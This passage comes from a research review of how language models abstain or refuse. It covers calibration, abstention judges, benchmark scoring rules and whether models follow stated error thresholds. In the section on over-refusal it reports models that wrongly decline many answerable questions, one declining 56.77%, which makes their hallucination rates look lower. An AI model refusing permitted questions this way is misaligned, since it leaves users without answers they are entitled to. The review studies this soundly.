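The full method certifies all the groups at once and falls back on a broader group's threshold when a narrower one does not accept a question. It reduced the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 84.9% to 47.8% on the ordinary mix. More groups also require more labels, because the method divides the allowed chance of failure among them. With 100 groups, certifying a 10% error limit at 95% confidence takes at least 73 error-free answers in each group, up from 29.

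The groups also have to cover changes that affect the error rate, such as a new prompt. A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the error rate to 20.3% under the old threshold. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%.

### Is the probability hidden or undefined?

One interpretation of these results is that a usable probability exists inside the model but current methods read it out badly. The calibration of base models and the success of probes on familiar data both support this. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that calibration training mainly improves how the model's later layers turn an existing signal into stated confidence. After this training, the model gave low confidence to most of the answers it still got wrong. Models' extra confidence in their own replies also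 looks like a readout fault, because whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on whose message it appears in.

Sample agreement and stated confidence do not always behave like probabilities. Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as asking where a film's director was born. Once the model knows who the director is, the remaining question should be no harder than the original. Yet for 31% of such questions, agreement among 16 samples was higher on the original. Some of these cases may be sampling noise, but the model's stated confidences were also inconsistent. Its confidences in different answers to the same question should have added up to 1, but their total differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

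Sometimes the model also lacks the information that would reveal its mistake. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depended on a special definition it had not seen. Stated confidence and disagreement among samples each had an AUROC of only about 0.62. When the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.46.

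The other interpretation is that the probability of being correct is undefined until someone chooses a correctness function. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines the confidence a model should have as its expected accuracy, measured against a given set of correct responses. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* defines calibration relative to a chosen way of grouping texts, so a model can be calibrated for one grouping but not another.

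Suppose a model replies "in 2008" when asked for a film's release date, and 95% of such replies give the right year. The chance of being correct is 0.95 if the year is enough, but zero if the answer must include the day and month. Reading the model's activations more accurately cannot determine which number Chow's rule should use.

The second interpretation is right about the definition, but the difference may matter little in practice for short factual questions. Most sensible correctness functions agree on those answers, so better ways of reading out confidence are worth pursuing. For long answers, the choice of correctness function can change which confidence scores work. An operator should therefore choose the correctness function and collect representative questions before fitting a confidence score, and check the score again whenever the function or the questions change.

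## What abstaining costs when the refusal is itself a text

Chow's rule usually treats the cost of abstaining as a constant *c*, which makes sense when every rejected character on a cheque goes to the same inspector. When a language model abstains, someone reads a sentence that can be helpful or useless, true or false, and that may be hard to distinguish from an answer.

### What counts as an abstention

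*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention research, lists five ways to abstain. A reply can state that the model cannot help, reject the question, present several views without choosing one, add a disclaimer to a cautious answer on a risky topic, or decline for lack of knowledge. Abstention can also be partial, as in "I can't be sure, but probably Canberra". The survey therefore replaces the yes-or-no selection function with a number between 0 (a full answer) and 1 (a full refusal).

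Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, classify abstentions in a different way. Their benchmark has more than 60,000 plausible names for things that do not exist, made by recombining parts of real names. One of them is "Battle for Wagner". Since any description of such a thing would be false, the model should abstain. Here are their five categories, with invented replies to the question of when this battle took place:

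| Category | Reply |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | "I don't know of a battle with that name." |
| Alternative | "You may mean the fighting at Fort Wagner in 1863." |
| Context | "Which war are you asking about?" |
| Decompose | "The name suggests a fight over a place called Wagner." |
| Presume | "The date of the battle is not recorded." |

Researchers disagree about which replies count as abstention. Jung and Gonen include replies that address a different question, while Wen and colleagues treat reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions.

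### How a judge detects abstention

Some studies detect abstentions by searching for phrases such as "I don't know" or by comparing each reply with typical refusals. These methods could easily miss "Leopards don't have wings", which is a good reply to a question about how fast winged leopards fly.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or other problems. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decides whether each reply is an abstention. Under its instructions, abstentions include replies that express uncertainty, ask for clarification, correct a false premise or answer every reading of an ambiguous question.

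The judge's labels matched human labels on 88% of test replies. It flagged 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. These figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 9% of answers. If a model abstained on 100 of 1,000 questions, a judge with these error rates would flag 83 of the abstentions and about 80 answers, so measured coverage would be about 84% instead of 90%. GPT-4o flagged fewer of the abstentions (77%) but only about 2% of answers, so it would measure coverage almost correctly in this case. Error rates on ordinary replies may be lower, because the researchers chose the test replies to include likely judging errors.

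The judge's prompt also reveals whether the model should have abstained, which could bias the verdict towards the expected behaviour.

Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions where it should have, while a version trained to reason at length abstained on 46%. The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final reply, which is normally all the judge reads. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, count phrases that express doubt in the reasoning and stop the model when they become unusually frequent.

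### Hedged answers and measured coverage

Suppose a model gives 50 plain right answers, 10 plain wrong ones, 15 hedged right ones, 15 hedged wrong ones and 10 refusals. If hedged answers count as answers, coverage is 90% and selective risk is 28%. If they count as abstentions, coverage is 60% and selective risk is 17%. The second count makes the model look much more cautious and more reliable, although its replies are the same.

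*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions whose answers are graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hedging does not change the grade of a complete answer. The grader's examples, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) also uses, include a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children. They mark "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct. A wrong name is graded incorrect even if the answer is hedged.

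AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Artificial Analysis, is more lenient than SimpleQA towards some hedged answers. In one example, asked who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, a model replies that it does not know, but that "it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The right answer is Ginet, and AA-Omniscience grades the reply "not attempted". SimpleQA marks a similar reply naming one right and one wrong footballer as incorrect.

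Tests with the same name can define "not attempted" differently. The SimpleQA grader in *Cortex* (2026) gives uncertain answers that label. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, a question also counts as not attempted if the grader fails to return a valid grade, so a technical fault in the grader lowers the model's measured coverage.

### Refusals that make false claims

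In Chow's theory a rejection is never right or wrong, but a language model abstains in words that can be false. "I don't know" is a claim about the model, "nobody knows" is a claim about human knowledge, and "that never happened" is a claim about the world. "Nobody knows whether Fermat's last theorem is true" was true until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. The last reply in the table about the Battle for Wagner is false because it implies that the battle took place.

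Jung and Gonen found false information in 11 of the 64 abstentions they inspected, or about 17%. For example, a reply can correctly deny knowing a term and then misdescribe a related one. The sample is small and the questions are unusual, but the problem could be significant because selective risk counts only errors in answers. If a system answers 700 of 1,000 questions with a 5% error rate, it gives 35 wrong answers. If 17% of its 300 refusals contain a false claim, that adds 51 misleading replies that the risk–coverage curve leaves out.

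### A cost that depends on the refusal text

Let *a* be a refusal text and *c*(*x*, *a*) its expected loss for the question *x*, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. If *p* is the chance that the best answer is right, the system should answer when

1 − *p* ≤ min over *a* of *c*(*x*, *a*),

and otherwise give the refusal text with the lowest cost.

Kirichenko and colleagues give the example "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" The answer depends on the dog's weight. A trivia question from Wei and colleagues asks for the exact date on which Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold. With invented losses, three possible replies to each question compare as follows:

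| Question | Reply | How the loss arises | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's dose | "50 mg" | 80% chance that this is wrong for her weight | 0.80 |
| Dog's dose | "I can't answer that" | 90% of owners call the vet (0.05); 10% guess (0.80) | 0.125 |
| Dog's dose | "How much does she weigh?" | Extra exchange (0.01); 2% chance of a wrong dose afterwards | 0.03 |
| Album | "October 23, 2018" | 60% chance of being wrong | 0.60 |
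| Album | "I don't know" | The user has to look it up | 0.50 |
| Album | "In autumn 2018, but I'm not sure of the date" | 10% chance of being wrong (1); otherwise too vague (0.30) | 0.37 |

The best replies are a clarifying question for the first question and a range for the second, neither of which is a plain answer or refusal.

Better refusals also raise the threshold for answering. If "I can't answer that" were the only alternative, the system should state a dose when it is at least 87.5% sure. Since it can ask about the dog's weight instead, at a loss of 0.03, it should be at least 97% sure before stating one. For the album, the threshold rises from 50% to 63%. A system that learns to refuse more helpfully should therefore answer fewer questions outright, even if its answers are as accurate as before.

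The loss from abstaining also depends on the user's situation and the kind of task. If the vet is closed and every owner guesses, a plain refusal has a loss of 0.80, the same as a guess from the model. In a quiz where blank and vague answers score nothing, the model should give the exact date even at 40% confidence. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models should never make up facts, but that in work such as coding, an attempt can be useful even if it might fail.

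This generalization keeps the form of Chow's rule but no longer assumes that the designer knows the cost in advance. The 0.37 for the album includes a 10% chance that "autumn 2018" is wrong. Calculating the cost of that refusal therefore requires estimating another probability of being correct, with all the difficulties of estimating one for an answer.

### Refusing questions the model could answer

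Over-refusal, which means declining questions a model should answer, can make the model look reliable. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest hallucination rate, counting only the answers it gave, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions. Jung and Gonen found a milder version of this pattern, in which the models that abstained most often on invented names also tended to abstain more on common, real ones.

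Kirichenko and colleagues report that over-refusal is rare, because nearly all abstentions in most of their datasets were appropriate. But the share of abstentions that are appropriate, called precision, depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose a model abstains on 66% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, 93% of its abstentions are appropriate. If only 5% are unanswerable, which may be closer to ordinary use, the figure is 41%. The share of answerable questions that a model refuses is a better measure of over-refusal, because it does not depend on how many unanswerable questions the test includes.

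### How users react

Nahar and colleagues had 599 people rate 18 replies each on a five-point scale. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were half right answers and half hallucinations. Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then hallucinations, then refusals, even though they rated hallucinations as less accurate than right answers.

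When users saw two refusals, adding a short reason, such as not finding enough information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The cost of one refusal can therefore depend on how many others the user has seen. The constant *c* cannot represent this, and *c*(*x*, *a*) can only if *x* includes the earlier conversation.

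Refusals did not make participants trust the remaining answers more, which is unsurprising because half of those answers were false in every group. A system that declined mainly the questions it would get wrong might earn more trust over time. Satisfaction is a poor measure of the loss because participants did not have to act on any false answers. But developers who train models on such ratings may reward hallucinations over refusals.

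Hedging has a different drawback, because it can lead users to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw the opening of a reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the answer or look it up later. They relied more on strongly worded replies in every language tested. That is useful if the wording matches the chance of being right. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers without making them more accurate.

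Clarifying questions can have the opposite effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock. Some of the assistant's recommendations broke one of the stated requirements. In one group, the assistant first asked two questions about the user's preferences:

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
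| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants were more satisfied when the assistant asked questions, but they checked its work less. They were especially likely to accept a fault in a part of the task that a question had covered. At these acceptance rates, asking questions would have to reduce the number of faulty recommendations by a quarter just to keep participants from accepting more of them unchanged. The 0.01 for an extra exchange in the dog example does not account for this drop in checking.

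Pointing to a source may have a similar side effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that access to sources may help users identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

### How benchmarks price abstention

SimpleQA's F-score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy among attempted ones. With *C* correct answers, *I* incorrect ones and *N* questions not attempted, it is

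F = 2*C* / (2*C* + 2*I* + *N*).

This rewards guessing at even lower confidence than the 50% that Wei and colleagues warn about. Attempting one more question adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so on a large test it raises the score whenever *p* is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing above 20% confidence, while one with an F-score of 80% gains only above 40%. The implied penalty for abstaining, 1 − F/2, therefore depends on how good the model already is. Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead, which Kalai and colleagues later developed with their stated threshold.

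AA-Omniscience uses such a penalty. Its main score is accuracy minus the percentage of incorrect answers, which sets *c* at 0.5. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused everything would score zero, which would have placed it fourth of 36 models in the original 2025 test.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of incorrect replies among all that are not fully correct, which is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures are enough to work out how the two models' replies divide:

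| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead of Fable 5.1 when a wrong answer loses a full point, but Fable 5.1 would be ahead if the penalty were less than about half a point.

Like the share of false answers, the hallucination rate alone does not penalize abstaining. Artificial Analysis combines it with accuracy in its Intelligence Index, a broader ranking of models. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, gives the weights as 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. If the index uses these figures without further adjustment, it can penalize a model for replacing a refusal with a correct answer. If Fable 5.1 did this once in every 100 questions, its accuracy would rise to 69%,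 but its 22 errors would be a share of 31 errors and refusals instead of 32. The combined contribution of the two measures would fall slightly, from 8.36 to 8.35 points.

### When a constant cost is good enough

A constant penalty for abstaining is still a workable approximation for short factual questions. Most refusals of such questions mean much the same thing, and the user's alternative is usually to look up the answer. Answers are also fairly easy to tell from refusals. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with SimpleQA's grader on only two.

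Small errors in the constant do little harm. If the system uses *c* where the true cost is *c*(*x*, *a*), it makes the wrong choice only when the chance of error lies between the two, and the extra expected loss is at most the difference between them. With true costs between 0.20 and 0.30, a constant of 0.25 adds at most 0.05 to the expected loss on any question, and nothing when the chance of error is below 0.20 or above 0.30.

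The approximation is much worse for an assistant that handles both dosage and trivia. The loss from a plain refusal is 0.125 in the dog example and 0.50 in the album example, so a constant halfway between them could add up to 0.19 to the expected loss on either question. For the dog, that equals a 19 percentage point higher chance of a wrong dose. An operator can reduce this problem by setting a separate constant for each kind of question. The refusal text should also stay the same, because replacing "I don't know" with a reply that names a good source lowers the loss from abstaining and so requires a higher threshold.

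## Whether models act on a stated cost of error

After an operator sets the costs of errors and refusals, a program can compare them with the chance that the model's answer is right, once the model has answered. If the model makes this decision instead, the system follows Chow's rule only if the model applies the threshold stated in its prompt.

Kalai and colleagues tested their own proposal in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The new wording gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. An answer with a chance *p* of being right earns *p* on average, so answering pays when *p* is above *t*, as under the earlier penalty. They tried it on four frontier models from 2025, using the SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as *t* rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored less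 than they would have by abstaining every time. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, quotes the results, which convert to these average points per question:

| Model | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstaining | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The gain over always abstaining equals coverage × (accuracy − *t*), where accuracy is the share of given answers that are right. All four models were therefore right less than 90% of the time when they answered at *t* = 0.9. They may still have followed the threshold, because a model that is 95% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time would answer and lose points.

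### Abstaining often is not the same as following the threshold

Moon lists three requirements for a model to benefit from a stated threshold. The model must be able to abstain, it must apply the threshold to its probability of being correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability. A high abstention rate is evidence only that the first requirement is met.

Moon's main tests put questions from TriviaQA and PopQA to 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. With the rule stated at 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

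Moon then added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 questions, including two larger models that Moon tested separately:

| Model and prompt | No threshold | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| The same, with the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
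| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| The same, with the added line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| The same, with the added line | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, the line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise.

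Other changes of wording had large effects. Three restatements of the 75% threshold produced abstention rates of 10%, 24% and 35%. When the prompt gave no threshold and told the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, they abstained 55% of the time.

The limited room for abstention to rise above 93% is at most part of the explanation. In four other models, abstention with the added line stayed between 38% and 66%, and raising the threshold increased it by at most 3.4 points.

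A model that acts on the stated cost of error could also have a flat abstention rate if it gave nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct, because it should then abstain at all three thresholds. Such pessimism would be unjustified here, since a calibrated score could be used to select 46% of the questions at *t* = 0.5, and 71% of the answers to those questions would be correct.

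Pessimism cannot explain why a model would abstain at *t* = 0.5 but answer the same question at *t* = 0.9, because its confidence would have to be both below 50% and above 90%. Without the added line, an average of 13.5% of questions showed at least one such reversal across five thresholds, rising to 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3. The stated threshold might itself change the model's confidence, and Moon's design cannot rule this out, but an operator could not rely on such a model either.

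### How the grader affects these results

Many of these abstentions were implicit. Under the rule alone at 0.75, 12.7% of replies explicitly abstained in the first sentence. Moon's main grader, a language model, classed another 7.7% as abstentions because of their content. Nearly all abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 were implicit, so a grader that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" missed them. On a random sample, the language model matched checked human labels 97.1% of the time, and the phrase search matched them 83.8% of the time.

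The effect of the added line is fairly safe from this problem because replies in that format were almost always explicit. The reversals are more vulnerable to it. With the phrase search, they occurred on 32% to 54% of questions for the OLMo 3 checkpoints but on at most 2.3% for the others.

It is even harder to establish whether the models declined the right questions. Moon compared their decisions with P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, at the same coverage. Under the main grader, the models withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) would have. On the four checkpoints where both graders allowed a comparison, switching from the main grader to the phrase search raised this figure from about 10 to about 30.

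### Supplying the probability

A model might fail because it cannot estimate its chance of being right, or because it does not compare that chance with the threshold. To separate these causes, Moon showed each checkpoint a question and its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain.

If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at *t* = 0.5 and withhold it at *t* = 0.9. If it is 95%, the model should give the answer at both thresholds. Moon's measure compares how much the threshold changes the decision in cases where it should, like the first, with how much it does in cases where it shouldn't, like the second. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

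This measure heavily penalizes gradual responses. Moon calculates that a model with correctly placed thresholds would score 0.55 with a fairly steep response but only 0.05 with a very gradual one. But the thresholds were also misplaced. The final version of OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 55% when *t* was 0.5 and at 68% when *t* was 0.9, so its threshold rose by 13 points instead of the correct 40. The probe is harder to interpret for Tulu 3, because that model's decisions depended about as much on its own P(True) as on the probability it was told.

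Models make the same decision better when they don't also have to answer a question. Without a real question and answer, the average score rose to 0.182, and Tulu 3's checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, had found a similar gap in six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, refusing was always the best choice. The models refused only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions under this rule, but 93% to 99% of equivalent gambles with no question to answer.

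Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate prompts: answer the question, estimate the chance that the answer is right, and decide whether to submit it. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, splitting the task raised GPT-4o's average score on medical questions from 0.16 to 0.48. Listing the same steps in a single prompt did not reliably help. Separate prompts also helped two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on the science questions, though both still scored below zero, which is the score for always refusing.

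These results suggest that many models can do the arithmetic but often fail to use it while answering. A model that responds well to a stated probability may still respond little to the threshold on real questions. For example, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on Moon's probe, but with the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on real questions by only 3.4 points.

### Evidence of a partial response

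Confidence influences abstention in some models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) turned SimpleQA into a four-option test and measured each model's confidence before offering a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence predicted abstention in all four models analysed. In GPT-4o, it was a much better predictor than question difficulty.

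They also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations directly by adding patterns associated with high or low confidence. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence has a causal effect on whether the model abstains, but the prompt stated no numerical threshold, so the experiment does not show that the model can adopt one.

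In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain below thresholds from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but far too often. Their fitted model implies that it was equally likely to answer or abstain in these cases:

| GPT-4o's calibrated confidence | Threshold at which it was undecided | Threshold under exact compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 10% | 60% |
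| 80% | about 46% | 80% |
| 90% | about 64% | 90% |

Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, although a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so Gemma's response is partly due to the choice of prompt.

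The detailed instruction may explain why these models responded more than Moon's. It had them choose an answer, rate it privately and compare the rating with the threshold, and it gave abstention its own number. The models were also larger, and the multiple-choice format avoided the problem of recognizing an abstention in free text.

### Rewards for abstaining and penalties for errors

Models may respond to one part of a scoring rule and ignore another. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, stated separate payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. If these are α, −β and γ, answering has the higher expected payoff when

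*p* > (β + γ) / (α + β).

They multiplied one payoff at a time by 100 for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The required confidence below follows from the formula, and the coverage from their reported error rates:

| Right / wrong / abstain | Confidence required to answer | Approximate coverage | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 41.8% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 44.5% |
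| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 42.5% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 43% | 28.5% |

Making the penalty for a wrong answer 100 times as large had almost no effect, although it should have stopped the model from answering unless it was nearly certain. The larger reward for abstaining changed the model's behaviour, but it still answered more than 40% of questions when answering could not score better than abstaining.

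This seems to conflict with Moon's result, because in Kalai and colleagues' wording *t* is itself the reward for abstaining, and raising it did little. Moon suggests that whether abstention earns a reward matters more than how large the reward is. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 is also a much smaller change than going from 0.4 to 40.

The full I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence estimate, states the payoffs and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Removing any one part changed how often GPT-5 mini answered. It answered 56% of questions with the full prompt, 76% without the payoffs, 68% without the principles and 25% without the confidence estimate. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain gave even less control over how often models answered. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%.

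Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM targeted errors 28.7% better on average than a threshold on stated confidence at the same coverage. Llama's 78% gain accounts for most of that average, and for GPT-5 mini the confidence threshold did better. A well-written prompt can therefore improve which questions a model declines, even if the numbers in the prompt do not work as a threshold.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to penalties. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, which should raise the confidence threshold for answering from about 9% to 99%. Across the models they tested, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, abstention rates on the hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam barely changed. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to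 answer made little difference.

### What happens inside the model

Part of the explanation may be that a tendency to answer forms early in the model's computation. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before the model writes anything, they take its score for the most likely token that would begin an answer and subtract its score for the most likely token that would begin a refusal. The sign of this difference matched whether the model went on to answer or refuse in 97.6% of cases.

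The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to typically about 5% of each model's components. Components in earlier layers shifted the decision towards answering, and those in later layers shifted it back, often by too little. A small classifier based on these components was right 12.2 percentage points more often than using the margin's sign.

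In reject-option terms, the margin is a confidence score to which the model applies a fixed threshold of zero. Nguyen and colleagues did not state different costs in the prompt, so their work helps explain why models answer too readily, but not why changing the stated penalty has so little effect.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

An external threshold avoids the need for the model to follow the rule. Moon told the models never to abstain, then released an answer only if its P(True) exceeded *t*. This required first converting P(True) into a calibrated probability using labelled answers. The table compares this with the prompt that offered "I abstain", averaged over the 12 checkpoints:

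| *t* | Answered, prompt | Answered, external | Right among answered, prompt | Right among answered, external | Gain over always abstaining, prompt | Gain over always abstaining, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | +0.008 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | +0.001 |

Raising the threshold on a fixed score can never increase coverage. The external threshold clearly earned more at 0.5, mainly because it answered more questions. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, P(True) was not clearly better at choosing them. The difference at 0.75 was too small to be conclusive, and at 0.9 both methods almost always abstained.

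These results used labels from the same questions as the test, though never an answer's own label. When Moon calibrated the external threshold on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA at *t* = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored 0.066 below always abstaining, which implies that only about half of its answers were right. The prompt scored 0.071 higher than the system. When Moon calibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the external threshold was too cautious but still beat the prompt at *t* = 0.5.

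Calibration doesn't change how P(True) ranks the answers, only where that ranking is divided between answering and abstaining, so the failure on PopQA came from dividing it in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in stated confidence. At high penalties, applying the correct threshold to it improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, but every model still scored lower than it would have by always abstaining, because overconfidence let too many wrong answers past the threshold.

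### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to teach OLMo 3 the rule by training it on examples that called for an answer only when the model's calibrated P(True) exceeded the stated threshold, which was either 0.5 or 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more permissive threshold that it had not seen in training.

Training on four thresholds worked better. Coverage fell from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and reversals almost disappeared. But asking the model to reply in a few words raised coverage at 0.75 from about 6% to 93%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold in only one kind of prompt, which is a serious weakness if users can change the prompt.

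This does not show that training must fail, since the same method, with two thresholds, gave Qwen2.5-7B a positive score at an unseen threshold of 0.75. Mohamadi and colleagues also got a much stronger response by training a separate model for each penalty than by stating the penalty to a single model. For now, it seems safer to treat a learned policy as having one operating point, measured with the prompt the operator will use.

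Stronger models may follow a stated threshold better. In three model families, the larger version responded more to the threshold in Moon's probe. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, the frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds, while the small models did not. All these studies used multiple-choice questions or questions with short, checkable answers, so they do not show how a model would apply a threshold to a biography with 50 claims.

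A good score at one threshold would not show that a newer model responds to the threshold it is given. OLMo 2 32B scored better than always abstaining under Moon's rule at 0.75, but only because its usual abstention rate happened to suit the test. It abstained on 40% of questions at *t* = 0.5 and 37% at *t* = 0.9. An operator should put the same questions to the model at several thresholds and check that coverage falls as the threshold rises and that accuracy among the answers stays above each threshold.

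An external threshold needs a different check, using labelled answers to the questions the system will face. For OLMo 3 at *t* = 0.75, calibrating with 100 labels gave a lower score than always abstaining, while 200 labels were enough to give a higher one.
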